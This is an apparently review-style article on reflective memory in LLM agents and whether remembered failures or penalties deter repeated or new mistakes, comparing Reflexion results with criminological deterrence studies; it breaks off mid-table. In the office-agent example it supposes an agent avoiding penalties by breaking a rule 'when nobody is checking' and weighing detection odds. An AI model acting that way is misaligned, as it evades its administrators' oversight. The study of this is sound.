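# Self-written memories of failure in language-model agents: avoiding repeated mistakes or foreseeing new penalties

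## What an agent can learn from a remembered penalty

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue a given passage. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The agent receives a goal and a description of its surroundings, chooses an action such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result as text, and chooses again. After a failed attempt, some agents write a short critique of what they did and read it before trying again. Reflexion, from 2023, is the best-known design of this kind.

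An agent's notes on its past failures could clearly stop it from repeating them, but whether they do more is uncertain. An agent penalized for one mistake might also avoid a similar one elsewhere, or hold back from an act it has never been penalized for because it expects a penalty. Criminologists have studied the same question in people for decades under the name of deterrence, and several of their distinctions apply to agents with some adjustment.

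### How notes change behaviour when the model stays the same

A trial, which some papers call an episode, is one complete attempt at a task, from the first observation to success, failure or timeout. A trajectory is the ordered record of the trial's actions and observations. An evaluator judges the trial, and may be the task environment itself, a set of automatic tests or another language model. The agent then writes a reflection, a text about why the trial failed and what to do differently. Reflections, or rules drawn from them, accumulate in a reflective memory.

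A language model's next action depends on its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its context, which is the text it is currently given. Agents of this type use a frozen model, so their weights stay the same after a failure, but their context can change. Suppose an agent is told to free up space on a drive, and its most likely next action is to delete a large old file. Adding the line "Last time I deleted a shared file without asking and lost ten points; ask the owner first" above the instruction makes the agent more likely to message the owner. Removing the line restores the original probabilities, because the weights never changed.

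Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes this loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\, R(M_t, x_t),\, g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $\pi$, with weights $\theta$, picks an action $a_t$ based on the current input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$ and whatever the reading function $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$. The writing function $U$ then updates the memory based on the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward-like signal $r_t$. In a frozen model $\theta$ does not change, so the agent can learn only through $M$. A lesson can therefore be lost if $U$ records it badly or $R$ fails to retrieve it. Du adds that a single bad entry can corrupt the memory for many steps afterwards.

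A memory store can improve an agent's performance considerably. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions, on which agents with an active memory completed over 80 percent of tasks and agents with only a long context completed roughly 45 percent. That result concerns memory in general, though, and remembered penalties might work differently. Experiments on reflective memory usually use ReAct for comparison, a standard agent that alternates written reasoning with actions and keeps nothing between trials.

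### A failure and a sanction

Suppose an office agent has the job of freeing space on a team's drive. It deletes a large file without asking anyone, and the file turns out to be a budget sheet that the whole team shares. If the agent needs those figures later in the same job and can't finish, that is a task failure. The agent missed its goal, but nobody penalized it. Suppose instead that the agent completes the job, but the administrator takes ten points off its score because the team has a rule against deleting shared files without asking. That is a sanction, a penalty that someone else imposes because the agent broke a rule.

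An agent can learn different things from the same deletion in these two cases. The task failure is evidence about the task, and the sensible response is to find a method that works. The sanction is evidence about what the administrator objects to and how likely they are to notice. The agent can then avoid a further loss in at least two ways, by asking first or by deleting files when nobody is checking. Repeating the deletion also tends to make the task fail again, whereas an agent could break the rule ten times and be penalized only once. Most experiments with reflective memory involve task failures, so applying their results to sanctions requires further argument.

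### Four tests of reach

How far does the effect of the ten lost points spread? It helps to separate four situations.

1. The repeat test. The agent faces the same job again, with the same drive and the same budget sheet. Does it ask before deleting the sheet?
2. The transfer test. The agent has to tidy a shared calendar and could cancel a colleague's booking without asking. The mistake is of the same kind, but nothing in the memory mentions calendars. Experimenters usually check this with held-out tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in building the memory.
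3. The first-offence test. The agent has never paid for this kind of mistake. Its memory may record that another agent lost points for sending a client list to an outside address. Or nobody has made the mistake yet, and the agent has to work out unaided that it would bring a penalty.
4. The announcement test. The administrator posts a notice: from Monday, agents that install software without approval will lose ten points. No agent has lost any so far.

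An agent that passes only the repeat test shows reactive avoidance, which means not repeating an act that earlier led to a failure or sanction for the same agent. The first-offence and announcement tests require anticipatory avoidance, which means holding back because of a failure or sanction that the agent expects but hasn't experienced. Transfer falls between the two, because the agent has experienced a failure or sanction, but for a different act. The more the calendar actually differs from the drive, the more foresight a pass shows.

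The cases are ordered by increasing distance from the agent's own experience, not necessarily by difficulty. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so an agent might easily obey a posted notice but fail to apply what it learned about a folder to a calendar.

A good score alone doesn't settle any of the four. The same agent also has to do worse without the memory, since otherwise the model would have asked anyway. With the memory, the agent should still delete its own temporary files without asking. An agent that never deletes anything after one penalty will pass the repeat test but be useless for freeing up space.

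### Punishment suffered and punishment observed

Criminologists traditionally distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of a punishment on the person punished, from general deterrence, the effect of the law's threats and other people's punishments on everyone else. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) traces specific deterrence to a person's own experience and general deterrence to vicarious learning, or learning from what happens to others. The repeat and transfer tests therefore concern specific deterrence, while the announcement test concerns general deterrence, as does the first-offence test when another agent has been penalised. A mistake that nobody has yet made fits neither category well, because the agent has no punishment to learn from and no explicit threat, and can only guess what the administrator would mind.

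Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued that the division between general and specific deterrence rests on faulty logic and that one theory can cover both. In their account, deterrence depends on experience of punishment and experience of escaping it, each of which may be direct or indirect. An agent's memory could hold all four kinds of experience: "I deleted a shared file and lost points", "I deleted one and nothing happened", "another agent lost points for it", and "another agent got away with it". A system that writes reflections only after failures will never record the escapes, so its memory will be a biased sample in which every deletion of a shared file ended badly.

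More than thirty years later, Mears and Stafford (2026), in *Deterrence*, still call the general/specific distinction "not in any clear way meaningful", because everyone has both personal and vicarious experience, and any new punishment adds to it. They predict that no sanction has a single deterrent effect; the effect depends on the whole combination of possible losses, rewards and past experience. They say this theory still needs testing. The objection is weaker for agents, since an experimenter can fill an agent's memory with exactly one kind of experience. But it still applies, because the text a model learned from is full of rules and punishments, so every LLM agent has a sort of indirect experience before a test begins.

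### What an arrest changes

Research on young offenders gives some idea of how much people learn from one penalty. *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) used data from Pathways to Desistance, which followed 1,354 young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court case over a serious offence, usually a felony. They were 16 on average when they enrolled. Every six months for three years, and yearly after that, interviewers asked them what crimes they had committed, including those the police never learned of, and how likely they thought they were to be caught. Anwar and Loughran modelled each participant as a Bayesian learner, who starts with an estimate of the risk and updates it on new evidence, in this case the ratio of arrests to self-reported crimes.

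Compared with no arrest, an arrest raised the perceived probability of getting caught by 6.3 percent for someone who had committed one crime. Loughran and colleagues estimated a similarly small average increase of about 5 percent across the crimes committed. Undetected crimes lowered the perceived probability. Experienced offenders responded less to an arrest than newcomers did, as one would expect if they already felt sure of their odds.

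Accounts of this study disagree on whether an arrest changed the perceived risk of only the same type of crime. According to Anwar and Loughran's published abstract, an arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault raised the perceived risk of both aggressive crimes and income-generating ones such as theft, with perhaps a slightly larger rise for aggressive crimes. They conclude that the updating is partly but not completely specific to the crime. Two summaries describe an effect on only the same type of crime: a later bulletin by Loughran and colleagues, and Reclaiming Futures' *Deterrence*, which members of the Pathways team wrote before the article came out. The article's own abstract deserves more trust than either summary, and it reports an effect that spread from assault to theft, two quite different crimes.

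Some spread from one crime to others would be unsurprising if people have one general sense of how likely they are to get caught. Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues, in *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms*, looked for such a sense among 985 New Zealanders between the ages of 18 and 38. Interviewers asked them how often they would get caught if they committed a given crime, such as shoplifting, car theft, burglary or fraud, on ten different days. The researchers concluded that the perception may be general, that it forms early in life, and that people revise it when their circumstances change.

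The effect of an arrest may also be short-lived. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) draws on the Pathways data and the Denver Youth Survey, and reports a relatively large rise in perceived risk among people arrested recently and a small, statistically insignificant rise among those arrested earlier in the period the interview covered. A stored reflection doesn't fade in this way, because its text stays the same from trial to trial. It can be lost, however, if an agent repeatedly summarises its history to save space, since rare details drop out. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive one round of compression but tends to be gone by the third.

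People seem to learn less reliably from others' punishments than from their own. Another person's punishment also shows that someone else was willing to offend. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, studied young males in two American surveys. Their own arrests raised the perceived probability of arrest, and their undetected crimes lowered it. A sibling's crimes also lowered it, but Lochner's introduction reports no response to the sibling's arrest. (The summary on the paper's cover does claim one, so this finding is shaky.) *Direct and Indirect Experiential Effects in an Updating Model of Deterrence* extends Anwar and Loughran's model to participants' families and reports a similar pattern. Relatives who offended and escaped arrest lowered perceived risk most, and relatives' crimes appeared to lower it whether or not an arrest followed.

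The gap between direct and vicarious experience could be narrower for an LLM agent than for a person. The agent reads both its own past and another agent's past as text in its context, and neither has changed its frozen weights. The only difference may be whether the note begins with "I" or with another agent's name. This is a guess that experiments could test.

### Why information alone does not deter

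All these studies measure beliefs about risk, but as Loughran and colleagues put it, an arrest deters only if it raises the perceived risk and that rise then makes a further offence less likely. In *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime*, Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart also point out that economic models typically assume people already know the probability of capture. In such models, neither being punished nor seeing someone else punished changes anything. Similarly, a remembered penalty would add no new information for an agent whose instructions already state the rule, the penalty and the odds of being caught, though it could still add emphasis.

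Robinson and Darley doubt that changing legal rules does much to deter crime. They argue that a rule deters only if a potential offender knows it, can use that knowledge at the moment of choice, and expects to lose more than they gain by breaking it. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls these conditions knowledge, immediacy and weighting.

For the office agent, knowledge means that its memory records the penalty and that it predicts the penalty will apply again. Immediacy depends largely on retrieval, because the agent must retrieve a note about a deleted budget sheet when it is about to cancel a booking. Du observes that the agent's immediate input is often a poor search query and that the most similar record is frequently not the most useful one. The agent may also overlook a note that is already in its context, since models recall material from the middle of a long context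 less reliably than material at either end.

Weighting is where the arithmetic comes in. In Lochner's model, which follows the economist Gary Becker, a person commits a crime if and only if

$$B > J \times E(\pi)$$

where $B$ is the benefit, $J$ the punishment and $E(\pi)$ the probability of arrest that the person expects, given everything seen so far. Say that deleting without asking saves the office agent effort worth 4 points, and the penalty is 10. Deletion then pays as long as the agent puts the chance of detection below 40 percent. A remembered penalty that lifts its estimate from 15 to 25 percent has taught it something, and it will still delete the file.

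Loughran and colleagues report a similar pattern in the Pathways data. Where participants put the risk below about 30 percent, offending did not fall as perceived risk rose. Between 30 and 90 percent it fell steadily, and above 90 percent it fell faster. The size of the punishment mattered less than the formula would suggest. Young people whom courts had sent to institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers compared individuals with similar backgrounds, and longer stays brought no further reduction in arrests. Benefits also matter. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found in *Deterring Delinquents* (2006) that theft and violence among high-risk youth in Denver varied with excitement, social status and opportunity as well as perceived risk.

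Whether an LLM agent weighs anything in this sense is uncertain. Points matter to it only as far as its training or instructions make them matter. Its reflection also usually contains advice next to the record of the loss, and an agent that reads "ask the owner first" may simply follow that advice. Doing so would be enough to pass the repeat test, even if the penalty did not deter the agent. An experimenter can distinguish deterrence from advice-following by keeping the advice fixed, varying the penalty or the chance of detection, and checking whether the agent's choices change.

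## Reflexion: retrying a task with a written critique

Reflexion is about the simplest possible agent with a reflective memory, because it uses its critiques only to retry the task it has just failed. Shinn, Berman and colleagues introduced the design in *Reflexion* (2023), and researchers still use it as a baseline. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), for example, runs it with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original experiments involve only task failures, not sanctions.

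### The loop

Reflexion uses an actor that chooses actions, an evaluator that judges the finished trial, and a self-reflection model that writes the critique. The actor and the self-reflection model can be the same frozen model with different prompts.

1. The actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory $\tau_0$. During the trial, the growing trajectory is the agent's short-term memory.
2. The evaluator $M_e$ scores the trajectory, $r_0 = M_e(\tau_0)$. The score may be nothing more than "success" or "fail".
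3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection $sr_0$.
4. The program adds $sr_0$ to the long-term memory. Shinn and colleagues usually kept between one and three reflections so that the text would fit in the model's context, and dropped the oldest when the memory was full.
5. The program resets the environment, and the actor starts the same task from the beginning with the stored reflections in its context.

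The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the agent runs out of trials. The old trajectory doesn't carry over to the new trial, so the agent loses any detail it left out of its reflection, except in programming tasks, where the actor also sees its previous code and the test results.

Valiente and Pilly (2024), in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, write the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, as

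$$\pi(a_t \mid I,\; c_{t-1},\; o_t,\; rx^{\{1:e-1\}})$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ of trial $e$, $I$ is the task description, $c_{t-1}$ is the trajectory so far in this trial, $o_t$ is the latest observation, and $rx^{\{1:e-1\}}$ stands for the reflections from all earlier trials. The original design keeps only the last few reflections. Without the reflections, which carry lessons from one trial to the next, the formula describes ReAct.

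This setting is very favourable for using a remembered failure. In Du's notation, the reading function $R$ returns the whole memory, so the agent has the right note in its context from the first step. The note is also about the same task the agent is retrying.

### A mug and a desk lamp

One of the test environments is ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Shinn and colleagues print two trials in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, it opened one drawer after another before reaching desk 1, which held both a mug and a lamp. It picked up the mug but left to look for a lamp. At desk 2, which had no lamp, it twice tried to switch on "desklamp 1". Nothing happened, and the trial failed.

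The agent wrote in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. In the second trial, it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

The diagnosis in this reflection is doubtful. Both objects were on the same desk, and the agent took the mug first in the successful trial too, so the order of the search was probably not the problem. The useful part seems to have been the location of the lamp, which helps only in that simulated room.

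Other reflections contain advice that is easier to apply elsewhere. In an example from Valiente and Pilly, an agent that had failed to heat a tomato on a stove burner wrote that it would try the oven or microwave next time. In a later trial, the microwave worked. That advice might well help in another kitchen, but the example only shows the agent using it on the same tomato in the same kitchen.

### The 2023 results

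Shinn and colleagues ran 134 ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-3 as the model and ReAct as the actor. The game reports only when a task is complete, so they needed another way to detect failure. One version used a hand-written rule that made the agent stop and reflect if it had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. Another had a language model judge. With the hand-written rule, the Reflexion agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline agent got the same resets but wrote no reflections, and it stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. Shinn and colleagues put the gain at 22 percentage points. Many of the baseline's failures came from acting as if it held an object it had never picked up, and reflection removed almost all of these.

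HotpotQA consists of questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and reported to the agent whether they matched. On 100 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4 with ReAct rose from 39 to 51 percent. When the agent received the relevant passages and only had to reason about them, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68 to 80 percent. The baseline agents could also retry, but they never solved a question they had failed the first time.

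The best-known result comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent wrote up to six tests for its own program, ran them, and reflected on any failures. It solved 91 percent of the Python problems, while GPT-4 alone solved 80 percent in a single attempt. On MBPP, a similar set, the agent did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1 against 80.1 percent), probably because of its self-written tests. The agent stopped and submitted a program once it passed all of them, but such programs were wrong 16.3 percent of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval.

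Two further results suggest limits to Reflexion. A much weaker model, starchat-beta, solved 26 percent of the HumanEval problems both with and without reflection. The other result comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that need a lot of varied exploration.

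Reflexion also examines which parts of its design matter by removing either the tests or the reflection, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the programming language Rust.

| Version of the agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct, and it damaged some programs by editing them. Without reflection, it saw the test failures but gained nothing from them. Reflexion therefore seems to need both tests and reflection, although an 8-point difference on 50 problems is four programs.

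A further ablation on HotpotQA separated the effect of the critique from that of the record of the failure. One agent reread its most recent trajectory, and another also wrote a reflection. The second gained 8 percentage points more, which suggested that writing down the lesson helps more than rereading the record alone.

### What a successful retry is evidence of

All of these experiments are versions of the repeat test from the previous section. The agent faces the same room, question or programming problem again, so success shows at most that it avoided a mistake it already knew about. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*, for example, uses a reflection prompt requesting advice for the next attempt "on the SAME task". The agent gets no chance to apply the advice to a different task or to foresee a failure it hasn't had.

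Even reactive avoidance is hard to establish this way, because an agent with an element of chance in its choices will sometimes succeed on a second attempt without having learned anything. Suppose its chance of success is 30 percent each time. Over six independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

A fair test therefore compares Reflexion with an agent that gets as many attempts but no memory. Shinn and colleagues made this comparison on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, but not for the headline HumanEval result, where GPT-4 alone got one attempt while the Reflexion agent could revise its program. The Rust experiment helps somewhat, because the version with tests but no reflection could also revise its program, and its score did not improve.

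One example in the Reflexion paper shows a retry succeeding despite its reflection. The question asks for the best-known role, in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*, of an actor who starred in *Grown-Ups*. The agent first looked up Gorden Kaye, who wasn't in *Grown-Ups*, and answered with his role. The reflection printed with the example recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. In the second trial, the agent searched for Sam Kelly, who was in the cast, and got the answer right.

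The evaluator's feedback can also reveal part of the answer. In another example, the agent had to say whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty had been a member of more bands. It answered Doherty, and the evaluator marked this incorrect, which left Craig as the only other candidate. On the second attempt, the agent counted seven bands for each musician but still answered Craig, which was correct.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

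A more basic objection is that language models are bad judges of their own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 95.5 to 89 percent after two rounds. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent. Revision works only if the model can tell which answers are wrong, and on the math problems GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer.

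When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7 percent, partly because the model could no longer change an answer that was already right. They argue that Reflexion's HotpotQA gains depend on the same kind of help, but an agent with access to the correct answer has little need to work it out.

One defense of Reflexion is that most of its feedback is legitimate. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class Reflexion's HotpotQA test as unrealistic because its feedback uses the correct answers. They accept the ALFWorld and programming tests as fair, since a game environment or a program that runs code would also be available in practice. They conclude that models can improve their answers when they receive reliable feedback, and that producing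 such feedback is the bottleneck.

The Rust experiment supports both sides. Reflection raised the score to 68 percent with tests and lowered it to 52 percent without them, as Huang and colleagues would expect. The programming feedback is only partly external, because the model writes the tests and the computer only runs them. A sanction would be fully external feedback, because an administrator who deducts ten points tells the agent that something was wrong. But if the administrator catches only some offences, the agent gets no signal about the rest.

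Later work only partly answers the objection. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that self-correction methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Models that already reason at length before they answer gained little more from these methods, which also took much more time.

*Illusions of reflection* (2025) bears more directly on repeated mistakes. Reflection raised the pass rate of every model in its open-ended task. Yet across 567 attempts after reflection, the models repeated the original category of failure 85.36 percent of the time, more than chance would predict. Since models can succeed more often and still have a strong tendency to repeat the same kind of mistake, avoidance is worth measuring separately, as the benchmark BenchTrace does.

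### Reflection against a plain retry

By 2026, several groups had compared reflection with retrying without any memory. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same first attempt and up to six trials in total, so any difference had to arise after the first trial. They used WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small computer-control tasks. Each MiniWoB trial presents a new instance of the same type of task, so a lesson has to generalize slightly more than in the original experiments.

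| Environment | Model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| MiniWoB | GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| MiniWoB | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| WebShop | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| WebShop | GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| WebShop | GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

Reflection helped two models and hurt the third, so its effect depends heavily on the model. The largest gain was 16 points (95 percent interval: 8 to 25), with GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop. This gain shows that the method's failure on WebShop in 2023 was not inherent to the task.

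Bai and colleagues also reran ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini. The agent still wrote reflections, but the program sometimes withheld them from the next trial. On HotpotQA, the agent that never saw its reflections rose from 36 to 50 percent over five trials, while the agent that always saw them finished at 49. In 2023, by contrast, the baseline agents never got a question right after first failing it. On ALFWorld, the agent that always saw its reflections finished at 76.1 percent and the agent that never did finished at 74.6. The best result, 81.3 percent, came from withholding the reflections a quarter of the time.

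The overall difference on ALFWorld was small, but reflections clearly changed what the agent did. With constant reflection, the agent solved 15 tasks that the memory-free agent missed, but failed 13 that the memory-free agent solved. Reflections helped when they pointed to a useful correction, and hurt when they tied the agent to a poor explanation and a fresh attempt would have found another route.

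*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar problem in small code models, which tend to reproduce their earlier program when shown it. Reflection weakened this tendency, but with a model of 1.5 billion parameters it scored 6.1 points lower than generating a new program without showing the model the old one. With 7 billion parameters, reflection matched that method but used 2.5 times as many output tokens, the units of text that a model generates.

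Bai and colleagues' remedy keeps the record of failures but asks a language model to divide the remaining trials among several plans. After a failed purchase of foundation make-up, for example, the model assigned three of the five remaining trials to a different product, two to checking the current product's options, and none to repeating the purchase. The next trial succeeded. This method beat plain retry in all six settings, by between 1.6 and 17 points, although the intervals for GLM-4.7-FlashX include zero. Remembering a failure may therefore be less of a problem than basing every later attempt on one explanation of it.

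The most favourable recent evidence comes from *DecompGym* (2026), where agents design algorithms that break large optimisation problems into parts. Of 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94, while one retry from scratch solved 67. By the tenth attempt, reflection's overall lead had shrunk from 27 cases to seven, so it mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. The reflecting agent also received its previous program and the judge's written reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

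How detailed the feedback is also seems to matter. In 43 of the 59 reflection retries that failed, the agent's solution wasn't good enough, and after this type of failure the agent learns only that it missed the target. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this type, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without.

In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the written lesson. They retried 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini to fix real bugs in Python projects, each under five conditions. A plain retry fixed 29.8 percent. Retries with some memory of the failure fixed between 5.5 and 9.9 percentage points more, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Retries with the written lesson fixed 1.7 points fewer than retries with the transcript it summarised, with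 an interval from 8.7 points fewer to 4.9 points more. This result does not support the 2023 finding that a reflection helps beyond the raw record, though the interval is too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

The follow-up experiment also tested a notice that the previous attempt had failed, with no further information. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a bare penalty, and it produced no significant change with either model. Giving gpt-5.4-mini the full transcript fixed 12.2 points more failures than giving it the notice, in a run that covered 156 of the 181 failures. With the larger gpt-5.4, the difference was not significant.

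## Remembered scores without an explanation

Ye and colleagues' bare notice of failure did little to help the next attempt, but it also left out what the agent had tried. An agent could instead keep a full log of its actions and their scores, without explaining what went wrong. If such a log is enough to change the agent's behaviour, a recorded penalty might deter it without an explanation. Otherwise, the written explanation in a reflection may be what changes behaviour.

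### Scores in the prompt

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights so that highly rewarded actions become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. In-context reinforcement learning aims for the same result with a frozen model. A program puts the model's past answers and their rewards in the prompt, and the model answers again. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context for trial $t$ as

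$$C_t = \big(\phi(\tau_i, r_i)\big)_{i=1}^{t-1}$$

where $i$ runs through all the earlier trials in order, $\tau_i$ is the trajectory of trial $i$, $r_i$ is its reward, and $\phi$ is the rule that turns the pair into text. In the plainest version, $\phi$ copies out both unchanged. In Reflexion, it replaces them with a critique.

In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach 24. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt with three attempts at 4, 9, 10 and 13. A judge gives each step 3 points if the remaining numbers can surely make 24, 1 if they probably can, and 0 if they can't.

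| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 − 4 = 6 (3 points) | 13 − 6 = 7 (0) | 9 × 7 = 63 (0) | 3 |
| B | 10 + 4 = 14 (0) | 14 + 9 = 23 (0) | 23 + 13 = 36 (0) | 0 |
| C | 9 + 10 = 19 (3) | 19 − 13 = 6 (3) | 6 + 4 = 10 (0) | 6 |

All three attempts fail, but the scores contain a strong hint. Attempt C went wrong only at its last step, when 6 and 4 remained and multiplying them would have given 24.

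If the model now solves the puzzle, it may have used the scores, or it may have reworked old attempts without regard to them. Swapping the scores of B and C would help show which. After the swap, a model that learns from reward should build on B's hopeless start, while a model that only imitates what is in its prompt should do the same as before.

### Wrong answers that get in the way

An early test of the idea used 2024 models and a bandit problem, a reinforcement learning problem where each trial consists of a single action. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort queries into categories without ever seeing the list of categories. In Banking77, for example, a bank customer's query belongs to one of 77 types. After each answer, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying whether the answer was right or wrong.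 Every query was new, so the feedback could help only if the model applied it to different queries.

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Banking77 fell from 17.2 to 10.4 percent when the prompt kept all past answers, but rose from 15.2 to 64.8 percent when the program dropped the wrong ones. The starting points differ because the two runs used different amounts of randomness. On CLINC150, which has 150 categories, accuracy rose from 24.6 to only 29.2 percent with the wrong answers and from 9.2 to 83.6 percent without them.

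The successful version is only limited evidence about learning from reward. The program used the reward to discard the failures, so the model only had to follow a list of correct examples. Finding those examples still took exploration, as Monea and colleagues point out, but the model never had to learn from a penalty.

Their other method gave the model a new random sample of past answers for each query. It made learning more stable, and they used it with Llama to compare different kinds of feedback.

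| Past answers in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Wrong answers only, marked wrong | 21.4% | 20.8% |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All answers, feedback inverted | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| All answers, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Correct answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

True feedback beat no feedback by 15 and 19 points, so the model used it. With missing or inverted feedback, the model still gained between 11 and 20 points in these runs, although Monea and colleagues call those gains negligible. Some of the improvement therefore came from seeing past answers, regardless of the feedback.

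The row with only wrong answers is the closest to a memory of pure punishment, and the model learned almost nothing from it. One reason is that a wrong answer rules out only one of 77 categories, while a correct answer identifies the right one. But this doesn't explain why adding wrong answers to the correct ones lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on both tasks. That drop suggests that the model partly imitated the wrong answers despite the label. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, didn't clearly avoid this problem, since its accuracy tended to fall over time on four of the five tasks when the prompt included all answers.

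Monea and colleagues suggest that models may learn from mistakes only when they reason about them explicitly. In their set-up, the model had to name a category immediately, so it could not reason about its mistakes first.

### Attempts that improve with their scores

Song and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion a year later. They gave GPT-4.1 up to 50 attempts at each of 100 Game of 24 puzzles, with all earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. They alternated between instructing it to give an answer unlike any previous one and instructing it to give one that would earn a higher reward. GPT-4.1 also scored the attempts, so the scores could be wrong.

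With scored attempts in its memory, the model solved 90 percent of the puzzles at least once. Independent attempts without a memory solved 49 percent, even though a checker with access to the true results picked the best attempt, and Reflexion solved 44 percent. Extra chances to get lucky therefore can't explain the gain. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini's best score on each task averaged 88 out of 100 with scored attempts, 75 with independent attempts and 74 with Reflexion.

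In another experiment, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. The reward was ROUGE recall, the proportion of the real abstract's wording that the model reproduced. Recall reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for Reflexion. Longer texts tend to have higher recall, so length could explain part of this gain.

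Setting every reward to zero lowered performance, as did removing the rewards and always asking for something different. These results don't establish how much of the improvement depended on the scores, because neither change isolates the reward. Zeros everywhere would mislead the model about attempt C, whose first two steps were worth keeping, and the second change altered the instructions as well as the scores.

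Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, the components that determine how strongly each part of the context influences the next word. They attached random rewards to the model's earlier answers and found that 597 of 2,048 heads responded to the reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these 597, 348 put more weight on answers with low rewards and 249 on answers with high rewards. The model clearly processes the scores, but this measurement doesn't show whether its answers change as a result.

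### False scores

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing control in 2026. Their main model was Qwen-3.5-9B, and they used 40 tasks each from ScienceWorld and from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of the two programming sets in the Reflexion paper. The model retried each task with its past attempts in the prompt. In one condition, the attempts were shown with their true rewards. In the others, the rewards were random, missing, or flipped so that the best attempt had the lowest score.

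All four versions beat independent attempts, and their improvement curves were almost the same. Flipped rewards did slightly worse than true ones on the programming tasks. On ScienceWorld, true rewards finished 2 points above no rewards, with a 95 percent interval from 7 points below to 11 above, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Each model built up its own memory, so the attempts in the prompt could differ between these versions. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave every version the same five attempts. Across six models and 360 combinations of model and task, past attempts with true rewards beat no memory in 147 cases. True rewards also beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those cases. Ties counted as evidence that the reward didn't matter, so 14 is probably too low.

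Their next experiment is the most directly relevant to repeated mistakes. They put ten attempts at a programming problem in the prompt and measured how often Qwen wrote a program with the same structure as the worst or best attempt.

| Prompt | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
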